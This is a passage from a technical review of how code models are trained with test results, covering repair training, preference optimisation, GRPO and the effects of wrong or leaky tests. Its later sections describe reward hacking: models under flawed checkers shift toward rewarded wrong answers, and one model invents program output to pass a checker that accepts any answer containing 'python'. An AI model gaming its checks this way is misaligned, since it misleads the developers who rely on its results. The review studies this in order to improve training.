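*Dr. Boot*, a master's thesis by van der Vleuten (2023), makes a more direct comparison. One group of models trained repeatedly on their own correct answers, with a reference solution wherever they failed. Another group also practised repairing incorrect programs. On MBPP, repair practice with error messages raised first-answer pass@1 from 11.44% to 13.26%. On APPS, a harder set of contest problems, it lowered pass@1 from 0.28% to 0.19%. The MBPP result is some evidence that learning to repair can improve first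 answers, but the model had only 770 million parameters, and the APPS scores are too low to mean much.

### Repair compared with trying again

A model that repairs its answer gets two chances to pass, so its score should be compared with the score from two independent attempts. In van der Vleuten's study, the models trained on error messages solved 18.05% of MBPP tasks with one attempt and one repair, and 19.74% with two independent attempts. The main results in *LEDEX* include scores without repair for one and ten attempts but not for two, so they don't show how much of the gain after repair came from the extra chance.

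*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested whether including the failed program in the prompt helps existing models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters when they retry a task. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 56.6% of MBPP+ tasks on its first attempt. With up to eight retries, it reached 68.8% when the prompt included its failed program and the test output, but 74.9% when the prompt contained only the original task. Telling the model only that its program was wrong worked as well as giving it the test output. At 7 billion parameters, retrying with and without the failed program gave about the same result.

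Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. This resembles copying a bug from the prompt, except that the model wrote the bug itself. Repair training might reduce this repetition, since every example ends with a changed program, but these experiments didn't include it.

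Repair can also break working code. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a benchmark of combinatorics problems, one round of repair by Qwen3-235B improved its programs for 385 tasks and made them worse for 274. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes models trained for repair that rewrite large parts of a program instead of finding the faulty line.

More recent methods train models to repair programs over several rounds of feedback. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) trains a second model to choose the best program in each round, and *MURPHY* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and measures self-correction. Success after several rounds doesn't show whether the first program contained fewer bugs.

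### Rewriting a buggy draft

Code models rarely succeed at finishing a function that already contains a bug, partly because they can only add text after the faulty line. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code*, trained models to rewrite the whole program, using the draft as a hint.

The researchers started with correct solutions to 3,000 contest problems and 875 MBPP tasks. They introduced bugs with seven kinds of automatic edit, such as changing an operator or a number, or removing a condition. They then cut each edited program off at a random point after the bug and trained the model to produce the complete original program from the task description and this draft. Of the 100,000 training examples, 46,364 had drafts without bugs, so that the model would also learn to leave good code alone. Tests played a smaller role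 here than in repair training. Contest judges had already accepted the target solutions, but drafts were labeled "buggy" because of the edit.

The researchers also trained a version that rewrites its answer three times. After each attempt, it keeps only as many lines as the original draft had and starts again from those. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval functions whose drafts contain a changed operator.

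| Model | Continue the draft | Delete the draft and start again | Trained to rewrite, one pass | Trained to rewrite, three passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen-2B | 3.1% | 9.3% | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| InCoder-6B | 1.0% | 6.9% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| CodeGen-16B | 17.5% | 30.4% | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| StarCoder | 18.2% | 35.4% | 36.1% | 37.8% |

In the earlier `below_zero` example, the fine-tuned CodeGen-2B changed `balance -= op` back to `balance += op` and finished the function correctly. But for the two larger models, deleting the draft worked almost as well as training. On real mistakes from contest submissions, StarCoder scored 29.9% without the draft and 31.8% after training.

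That small advantage may come from fine-tuning on thousands of correct programs, which the models that started again without the draft did not have, rather than from learning to handle buggy drafts. Comparing against a model fine-tuned on the same programs without any drafts would have separated the two effects. Another benefit of rewriting is that its correct solutions stayed closer to the intended program than those written from scratch.

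Training also made the models slightly worse at finishing correct drafts. A model that has learned not to rely on drafts will sometimes change a correct one. On HumanEval, CodeGen-2B fell from 54.9% to 52.1% and CodeGen-16B from 63.4% to 59.7%.

### Copied bugs and remembered bugs

Training on buggy drafts is the most direct remedy for copying bugs from the prompt because it changes what the model learns to write after a bug. In ordinary training data, the text after a buggy line was usually written by someone who hadn't noticed the bug, so a model that predicts this text well will often continue without correcting it. In the rewriting data, a correct program follows every buggy draft, so the model minimizes its penalty by giving all its probability to the correct program.

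But if a user provides only the docstring for `tail`, the model has no draft to correct and can still write a bug it learned in training. Rewriting benchmarks put the bug in the prompt, so they don't measure how often this happens.

An example in *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) shows how to tell whether a model copied a bug from its prompt or remembered it from training. GPT-4o had to adapt code containing a plus sign that was wrong for the new project. With the plus sign in the prompt, the model gave it a probability of 100%. When a placeholder replaced the plus sign, the model chose the right operator, so the mistake came from the prompt. If the model had still chosen the plus sign, memory or a misunderstanding of the task would have been a better explanation.

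The same check would work for models trained to rewrite buggy drafts. An experimenter could use the Java bugs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted by whether the buggy or fixed version was in the training corpus. The model would see only the correct code before each bug. If training on rewriting reduces memorized bugs, the model should write fewer of them than a version trained on the same correct programs without the buggy drafts. The reduction should appear for bugs that were in the corpus, not only for artificial ones.

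The three-pass version of the method comes a little closer to addressing remembered bugs, because its second training stage uses drafts the model wrote itself, some of which may contain mistakes it learned in pre-training. But the model is still learning to repair these mistakes after they appear.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that practice at recovering from errors can improve a model's answers to ordinary questions. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 2,147 problems that a small reasoning model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. They took one wrong answer to each problem, cut it off at a point where about half of continuations would still succeed, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to continue from there. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared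 with 40.7% after training on the same problems without the wrong beginnings.

These were first answers, with no wrong beginning in the prompt. However, a reasoning model can make a mistake and correct it before giving its final answer, so the gain may come from correcting mistakes better rather than making fewer. A model that writes `tail` without reasoning first cannot do this. The trained model also benefited less from correct beginnings, much like the models trained to rewrite drafts.

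### Preferring the passing program

Preference training affects which of two programs a model chooses to write, before either is in the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a coding assistant to explain why this is useful. The assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should make them less often than programmers do.

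Their method, known as DPO, needs a task *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. Human judges originally supplied the preferences, but for code a developer can run tests and pair a passing program with a failing one. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)]).

- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. Each ratio shows how much more or less likely training has made a program.
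- The term for *y*⁺ lowers the loss when the passing program becomes more likely.
- The term for *y*⁻ has a minus sign, so the loss also falls when the failing program becomes less likely.
- β controls how quickly the loss responds to these changes. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. With −log in front, the loss is large when training has favored the failing program and approaches zero when it has strongly favored the passing one.

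Suppose the model writes the correct `tail` 70% of the time and the buggy version 30%. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training moves the split to 90% and 10%, the loss falls to 0.628 with β = 0.1, and it keeps falling as the bug becomes rarer. Pre-training loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model writes the bug as often as it appears in the data.

But the loss depends only on the two programs in the pair. If the probability of the correct version fell from 70% to 35%, that of the buggy one fell from 30% to 5%, and the remaining 60% went to a third program, the loss would still fall, to 0.640. The model would rarely write the known bug, but it would also write the correct program half as often.

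Developers have built such pairs in several ways. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes collecting problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, then running models' answers against those tests. *CodeDPO* (2024) avoids outside tests by having the model generate and check its own code and tests. *SkelDPO* (2026) also measures speed by running each candidate 50 times. Weak tests can do more harm here than in filtering, because if the buggy `tail` passes them, it could become the preferred answer when paired with a program that crashes.

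### Small gains in first answers

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with KTO, a related method that labels each program good or bad and doesn't need pairs. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers kept at most one that passed and one that failed. They also developed a version of KTO that tests each function in a program separately. The table gives pass@1 for first answers.

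| Model and benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO with function tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 60.4% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval+ | 71.3% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 73.2% |
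| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

These results measure first answers, so the gains can't come from repair. But most are small. On HumanEval+, DPO raised the number of solved problems by only one or two out of 164. The study also included no model trained only on the passing programs, so we can't tell how much the failing ones contributed.

The function tests are the part most relevant to learned bugs. Labelling a whole program as failing penalises every function in it, even if only one is wrong. The function tests usually identified the code responsible. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions that had failed their own tests with correct versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen functions and 1.2% when they replaced functions that had passed.

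The functions' own tests also found faults that the main tests had missed. In each model's training data, between 1,194 and 1,428 programs passed the main tests but contained a function that failed its own. For example, a program that calls `tail` only with n = 2 could pass the main tests even if `tail` failed its own test with n = 0. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 11.9% on LiveCodeBench when the researchers ignored such disagreements during training, compared with 12.7% when they did not. The difference is small, but in the direction expected if penalising hidden bugs helps.

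Labels from a language model were a poor substitute for test results. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, so it labeled nearly half of the passing functions incorrect. Training on its labels gave worse results than training on the test results. In the filtering experiments by Gureja and colleagues, however, language models selected training solutions about as well as tests did. This may be because a filter needs only one good solution from several candidates, so rejecting other correct ones does little harm, while in preference training every correct function labeled incorrect teaches the model to avoid correct code.

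## Rewarding programs that pass their tests

Preference training usually relies on programs that the developer collected before training. As the model changes, those programs look less like the ones it writes. In reinforcement learning from tests, the model writes new programs throughout training and earns a reward when they pass. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes this as a change of goal from imitating reference solutions to optimizing directly for correctness that tests can verify.

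### One training step

Many recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For one programming task, a training step works like this:

1. The current model writes a group of programs, often eight.
2. A sandbox runs each program on the task's tests.
3. Each program receives a reward, which in the simplest version is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
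4. The training software compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the program's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and programs with a negative advantage become less likely.

The next step starts from the adjusted model. The advantage of program *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

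Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program gets 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

Training adjusts the model's parameters in the direction of the sum of *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) over the group. Here π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model writes program *y*ᵢ for task *x*, and ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. Every token in a program shares the same advantage *A*ᵢ, so a failing program's harmless lines become less likely along with the faulty one. Over many groups this should mostly cancel out, because the harmless lines also appear in passing programs.

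If all eight programs earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common. In *DHRCL*, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with groups of eight and a pass/fail reward, and about 66% of the groups had nearly equal rewards. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a model that never solves a problem makes no progress on it, while one that solves 10% of problems could reach 80%.

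### Which learned bugs the reward can reach

Suppose again that the model writes the buggy `tail` 30% of the time, and that one of the tests uses n = 0. A typical group might contain six correct programs and two buggy ones. Each correct program gets an advantage of +0.58 and each buggy one gets −1.73, so the bug becomes less likely. The process then repeats with the new model.

Imitation has no such effect, because it favors writing the bug as often as the data contains it. In reinforcement learning, let *b* be the probability of the bug, and let *T* and *F* again be the chances that the correct and the buggy version pass the tests. The average reward is

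(1 − *b*)*T* + *bF*,

which is highest at *b* = 0 whenever *T* is greater than *F*. The number of buggy files in the training data doesn't enter into it. The correction also applies to mistakes the model actually makes, whereas a set of example answers may contain nothing about them.

However, the model can learn from a group only if it writes both buggy and correct versions. As with filtering, a bug that it writes almost every time leaves few correct programs to learn from. A bug that it writes 1% of the time is absent from 92% of groups of eight (0.99⁸), so it is rarely corrected. Some learned bugs may never appear in training because they depend on a particular library or on the surrounding code in a large project, and the training tasks contain neither.

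The second requirement is a test that triggers the bug. If the tests only use n = 2, then *F* equals *T* and the average reward is the same for every value of *b*. The probability of the bug can still drift by chance, but the reward does not systematically lower it. This is a serious limitation for the Java bugs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues studied, because their projects' unit tests had missed them. Rewarding a model for passing those same tests would not train it to avoid the bugs.

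A reward may do little for a property it doesn't measure, such as speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the usual correctness reward with one that also measured running time. Qwen2.5-7B wrote correct programs about equally often when trained with either reward. But with the correctness reward, only 18.0% of its programs were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution, compared with 31.3% when the reward also measured running time.

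Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests makes equal rewards less common. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, it cut the share of groups with nearly equal rewards from 66% to 43%. But it can reward a bug. Suppose a group for the `tail` task has two correct programs, three with the bug and three that crash, and the bug fails only the one test of four that uses n = 0. With a pass/fail reward, each buggy program gets an advantage of −0.58. With partial credit, its reward is 0.75, the group mean is 0.53, and its advantage is +0.52. The training step therefore favors the bug, though less strongly than the correct version (+1.11). The bug's advantage becomes negative only when the model stops writing programs that crash.

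### From CodeRL to RLEF

CodeRL, which Le and colleagues published in 2022, was an early method of this kind. It learned from programs sampled in advance and gave each one a single reward based on how its run ended. The reward was 1 for passing, −0.3 for failing a test, and −0.6 for crashing.

*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made two main changes: the model wrote new programs during training, and the reward used more detail from the test run. When Python reported an error on a particular line, such as an undefined name or an index out of range, the penalty applied only to that line. A wrong output comes with no line number, so *RLTF* could narrow the penalty this way for many crashes but not for bugs like the one in `tail`.

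For programs that ran but failed some tests, RLTF used a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × (share of tests passed). The buggy `tail` would get 0.675 for passing three of four tests. RLTF subtracts from this the reward of the best program the model has written for that task so far. The result is −0.325 if that program passed every test, which makes the bug less likely, but +0.325 if it passed only half, which makes the bug more likely.

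RLTF raised a 770-million-parameter model's pass@1 on the APPS contest problems from 1.30% with supervised training alone to 1.45%. Both scores are so low that we can infer little from them about the method's value for current models.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) let the model see test results. Llama 3.1 wrote a program for a contest problem. If the program failed a public test, the model received the error or wrong output as text and tried again, up to three attempts in total. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every public and hidden test, and −1 otherwise. The researchers used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

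### Compared with supervised training

Gehring and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama models on successful attempts by the 70-billion-parameter version, so that version was trained on its own filtered answers. The table gives the share of CodeContests problems solved when a model is allowed three programs per problem, and either writes them independently or sees the test results after each failure.

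| Model and problem set | Independent, before | Independent, after RLEF | With feedback, before | With feedback, after supervised training | With feedback, after RLEF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, validation | 9.4% | 16.2% | 8.9% | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| 8B, test | 11.6% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| 70B, validation | 25.6% | 25.8% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 37.5% |
| 70B, test | 25.9% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 27.2% | 40.1% |

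When the models could use feedback, reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised training, by 12.9 percentage points for the larger model on the test set. Independent answers, written without feedback, are a better guide to learned bugs because the model can't use test results to repair its mistakes. The gains on these answers were inconsistent. The smaller model improved a lot on the validation problems, which the researchers also used to choose the final version of each model, but got worse on the test problems. The larger model improved only on the test problems.

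The reward may explain part of this, because it depends almost entirely on the last program. A model that writes a bug and then repairs it gets about the same reward as one that never writes it. In early experiments, Gehring and colleagues found that models could end up writing invalid code in their earlier attempts, so they added a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it. A first draft that is valid code but produces the wrong output gets no such penalty.

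When the models were trained to answer in a single attempt, with no chance to repair their programs, the larger model's score for independent answers on the test set rose from 25.9% to 27.3%, and the smaller model's fell from 11.6% to 9.9%.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, though on a counting task rather than programming. Qwen3-4B-Base learned the task either through GRPO or by fine-tuning on its own correct answers, with the same prompts and automatic checker in both cases. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher, depending on the prompts. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds, each on fresh answers, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

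So part of GRPO's advantage there probably came from training on up-to-date answers. The rest may have come from its use of wrong answers, which the fine-tuning discarded, although the methods also differ in other ways. The result fits the argument that correcting a model's own mistakes is useful, but the experiment covered only one kind of synthetic task and one small model.

### Software-engineering agents

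Researchers now also train agents that search a repository, edit files and run commands before submitting a fix. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, describes DeepSWE, an agent trained from Qwen3-32B using only test results as feedback. It received a reward of 1 if its final patch passed all the selected tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps on a pool of 4,500 tasks, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it fixed rose from about 23% to 42%.

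Jain's team also tried supervised training first, fine-tuning four versions of the same model on work by Claude models. The four versions were slightly weaker than SWE-agent-LM, another supervised agent, which scores 40.2%. Supervised training alone may therefore have come within a few points of the result from test rewards alone. When the team added reinforcement learning, all four versions stopped improving after roughly 100 steps.

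The choice of tasks also mattered. DeepSWE's recipe brought limited gains on two other task collections, where the model often failed every attempt at a task. Those attempts all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on successful attempts by stronger models, then applied a variant of GRPO with a pass/fail reward.

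| Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 61.4% |

After the second stage, the larger model fixed 18 more of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Most of its ability came from the first stage, since the original model scored only 6.2% when another group tested it with different agent software. The reinforcement learning was extra training, so a fair comparison would need a third model given an equal amount of extra training on more supervised examples.

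An agent can also raise its score by learning to submit its work on time, without writing fewer bugs. Early in this training, about 20% of the runs hit a limit before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing and revising tests. Song and colleagues found that 24.3% of the unsubmitted patches already fixed the issue, and they began submitting such patches automatically for half the usual reward.

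*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar sequence. Fine-tuning on successful attempts mainly taught the model to interact correctly with its environment. After more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model scored 39.0% on the same benchmark.

Rewarding a whole run can even make faulty code more common. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a model that controls a simulated robot by writing and running code in steps. Some runs succeeded after several crashes, and because the reward covered the entire run, training also reinforced the code that had crashed. The share of runs with runtime errors rose from under 5% to a peak of 69%, while the success rate at first kept rising. The share fell to 14% after the researchers cut off repeated failures and a small penalty for each crash took effect. Training could also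 reinforce a learned bug that an agent writes and then repairs, and a penalty for crashes would miss a bug that produces a wrong value without raising an error.

### Which errors become rarer

A higher pass rate can come from fewer syntax errors, fewer crashes or fewer wrong outputs. Bugs like the one in `tail` belong to the last group, because the program runs normally but returns the wrong value. Wang and colleagues sorted the results for Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. Their method, DHRCL, adds rewards for valid syntax, running without a crash and resembling a reference solution.

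Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, did the same for Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They applied GRPO to K2-Think and to K2-Think-SFT, a version without general reinforcement learning. The last column of the table gives wrong outputs as a share of the programs that finished running. For Verilog, the first column also includes code that breaks the language's rules on how parts of a circuit may connect.

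| Model | Invalid code | Crash or timeout | Wrong output | Pass | Wrong among those that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 8.0% | 14.5% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 42% |
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | 7.3% | 12.8% | 32.0% | 47.9% | 40% |
| GRPO, partial credit | 6.8% | 11.9% | 32.9% | 48.4% | 40% |
| DHRCL | 4.8% | 8.8% | 36.1% | 50.3% | 42% |
| K2-Think-SFT, before | 22.3% | n/a | 13.1% | 64.5% | 17% |
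| K2-Think-SFT, after GRPO | 11.6% | n/a | 16.6% | 71.8% | 19% |
| K2-Think, before | 18.8% | n/a | 14.0% | 67.1% | 17% |
| K2-Think, after GRPO | 10.3% | n/a | 16.7% | 73.1% | 19% |

In every case, training made more programs run and pass, but the share of wrong outputs either barely fell or went up. With the pass/fail reward, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose by 3.1 points, while its share of wrong outputs fell by only 0.7 points. DHRCL had the highest pass rate of the Qwen versions but also the most wrong outputs. The exact Qwen figures are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports 88.1% syntax accuracy for the original model, which would mean 11.9% invalid code instead of 8.0%.

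Earlier and more specialized experiments show the same pattern. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that RLTF reduced crashes and syntax errors more effectively than logic errors, and the share of programs that ran but failed a test increased. *RLPF* (2026) describes a reward for speed as well as correctness. Training with this reward cut compilation failures from 266 to 131 and raised the number of correct programs from 34 to 167. Most of the improvement came from more code fitting the required format and compiling.

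The hardware researchers go too far in concluding that such training merely teaches models to compile, because the totals can hide real corrections. A program that used to crash may now run and return a wrong value, while another that used to return a wrong value now passes. Programs that run only because of the training probably also come from harder tasks, which would raise the share of wrong outputs even if the model had become better at avoiding them.

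Liu, Yang and colleagues also tracked individual problems, classifying each of 156 by its most common result in ten attempts. For K2-Think, results improved on 19 problems and got worse on 2. For K2-Think-SFT, they improved on 46 and got worse on 34, including 13 that the model had usually solved before training and never solved afterward. Similar gains in the pass rate can therefore come with very different numbers of new errors.

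RLEF is an exception to the general pattern. After training, the first programs of both Llama models gave fewer wrong outputs on the public tests, but more of them exceeded the time limit. This is the best evidence here that training reduces learned bugs, though some of the drop in wrong outputs may only reflect slower programs, since a program that times out gives no output.

Some of the improvement in pass rates may not require running the code. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), replacing test results with static checks, which inspect a program without running it, raised the DiffuCoder model's score on HumanEval from 53.9% to 67.1%. The gains on MBPP and LiveCodeBench were below one point. On hard tasks, most programs had received almost no reward from the tests, so the static checks gave the model more to learn from. Such checks would probably miss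 the bug in `tail`, so a model could improve greatly on HumanEval and still write as many bugs of this kind.

### Reproduction of known bugs, before and after

Two literature searches covering 2025 and 2026 found no study that counted how often a model reproduced known historical bugs before and after reinforcement learning from tests. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

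The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. When Guo and colleagues tested it on Defects4J, it copied historical bugs about as often as the average for the other models they tested. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't remove the problem. But Guo and colleagues didn't report a comparable result for the model DeepSeek started from, so the rate could have fallen, risen or stayed the same during training.

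*BuggyMLE* (2026) studies a related skill, repairing bugs that researchers inserted into machine-learning code. Supervised training mainly taught a 9-billion-parameter model to use its tools reliably and make small edits instead of rewriting whole files. In one task with five bugs, the original model left two untouched, while the version trained with reinforcement learning fixed all five. The bugs were already in the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would write fewer bugs of its own.

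The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. A researcher could take versions of a model from just before and after reinforcement learning, and prompt both with the code that precedes each bug in Defects4J. Training can change a model's style, so besides counting exact copies of the bugs, the researcher should run the completed code on the Defects4J tests that expose each bug.

The results would be most informative if the researcher separated bugs that the training tests could trigger from those they could not. If the reward works as the formula suggests, bugs that the tests could trigger should become rarer. The others should stay about as common, unless the model has learned something more general, such as checking what happens at zero.

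## When the tests themselves are wrong

Filtering, preference training and reinforcement learning all rely on test results. If a result is wrong, running the code produces a mislabelled example, either a false positive or a false negative (a correct program that the tests reject).

One bad test can make a filter both keep buggy code and delete correct code. If a test is recorded from the buggy `tail` at n = 0, its expected output is the full list, so only the buggy version passes. Suppose 30 of 100 training files contain the bug. A filter that uses this test keeps those 30 and deletes the other 70, and a model trained on those 30 would write the bug every time.

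### How often tests are wrong

DeepMind met this problem in 2022 while building AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. The team checked two existing benchmarks and its own collection, CodeContests, both before and after adding tests to CodeContests. In each case, it picked 50 problems that a small version of the model had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem.

| Problem set | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
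| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | n/a |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

To make new tests, the team altered existing inputs, for instance by raising a number by one or swapping two characters. It then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. This works for contest problems because they come with many accepted solutions, which most code in repositories lacks.

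The 4% is two programs out of 50, and the drop came partly from the added tests and partly from removing problems with too few tests. The team removed those problems only from the parts of the collection used for evaluation. The training part had about 96 tests per problem, and its error rate could well be higher.

These percentages are shares of the accepted programs, so they depend on how hard the problems are as well as on the tests. If one program in 10,000 is correct and the tests accept one wrong program in 1,000, the accepted programs will include about ten wrong ones for every correct one. For CodeContests, the model wrote a million programs per problem, so there were many chances for a wrong one to pass the tests.

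Later audits of software-engineering tasks have mostly counted tasks instead of programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes one in which an automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for at least 25% of those in R2E-Gym, a collection used for training. Having a language model write extra tests does not reliably fix this, since 61.9% of such tests in the same study were defective and rejected the reference fix.

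### Random errors and the Youden index

The simplest way to study the effect of these errors is to assume that they are random, so that *T* and *F*, the shares of correct and wrong programs that the tests accept, are the same for every kind of mistake. The Youden index is the difference between them:

*J* = *T* − *F*.

Perfect tests have *J* = 1. *J* is 0 if the tests accept correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative if they accept wrong programs more often. If the model writes a wrong program with probability *b*, its average reward is *T* − *bJ*, so writing fewer wrong programs raises the reward only if *J* is positive.

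Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how quickly *b* changes under GRPO. On average, the advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This leads to

d*b*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *b*²(1 − *b*)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as the model writes both correct and wrong programs, so the sign of *J* decides whether wrong programs become rarer or more common. The last two factors shrink to zero as the model approaches writing only one kind, because there is then nothing to compare.

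If *T* = 0.95, *F* = 0.2, and half of the programs are wrong, then *J* is 0.75, σ is about 0.49, and the advantage gap is about 1.5, compared with 2 for perfect tests. Training is about three quarters as fast, but in this theory it still ends with no wrong programs.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But slower learning also lowers the final score when training length is fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in that study scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At *J* = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

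Smaller amounts of noise seem to do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP. Each time a task came up, they decided at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of programs. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average reward on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with correct results. It was 1.4 points below that baseline at 25%, 2.0 points below at 30%, and much further below from 40%.

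This work doesn't establish a noise threshold, although other papers cite it as showing tolerance of noise up to about 15%. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing results for individual programs did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score fell from 90.0 to 86.4 with individual reversals and to 89.1 with group reversals, although the individual version had only two runs. Reversing a whole group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average update to the model is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, or 70% of it at *p* = 0.15. Reversing individual results instead scrambles the comparisons within a group.

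The study provides little evidence about learned bugs, because its "correct" results came from MBPP's own three tests per problem. Any bug those tests always miss earned the full reward in every run, including the runs without noise, and didn't lower the final score.

### Errors that repeat every time

A wrong program that passes only by chance will fail on most other attempts, so training still makes it rarer. The buggy `tail` passes every time if no test uses n = 0, so *J* is 0 for this bug. With the recorded test that expects the full list, *T* is 0, *F* is 1 and *J* is −1, so training makes the bug more common. The same suite could still average a *J* of 0.75 over all wrong programs, which would hide both problems.

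Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied repeating errors by building them into a checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

False negatives mainly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A checker that rejects all correct answers to one kind of question would do more lasting harm, because the model could never earn a reward on those questions.

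False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly all wrong answers earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had started to write Python-like code and invent its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

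The collapse shows the limits of *J*, which could not be negative here because the checker never rejected a correct answer (*T* was 1). *F* averages over all wrong answers, but one kind of wrong answer earned the full reward every time, and the model shifted toward it. When the checker accepted close answers only on one side of the correct value, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the final results were worse.

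Two things predicted the outcome much better: how often the model showed the rewarded behavior before training, and whether answers that showed it tended to be correct. By this reasoning, the riskiest gap in a test suite is one that accepts a bug the model already writes often.

The comparison with code is loose, however. One word was enough to pass the arithmetic checker on every question, but the gaps in unit tests differ from task to task, so a model usually can't learn a single habit that gets wrong programs through all the tests.

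### Training on a leaky test suite

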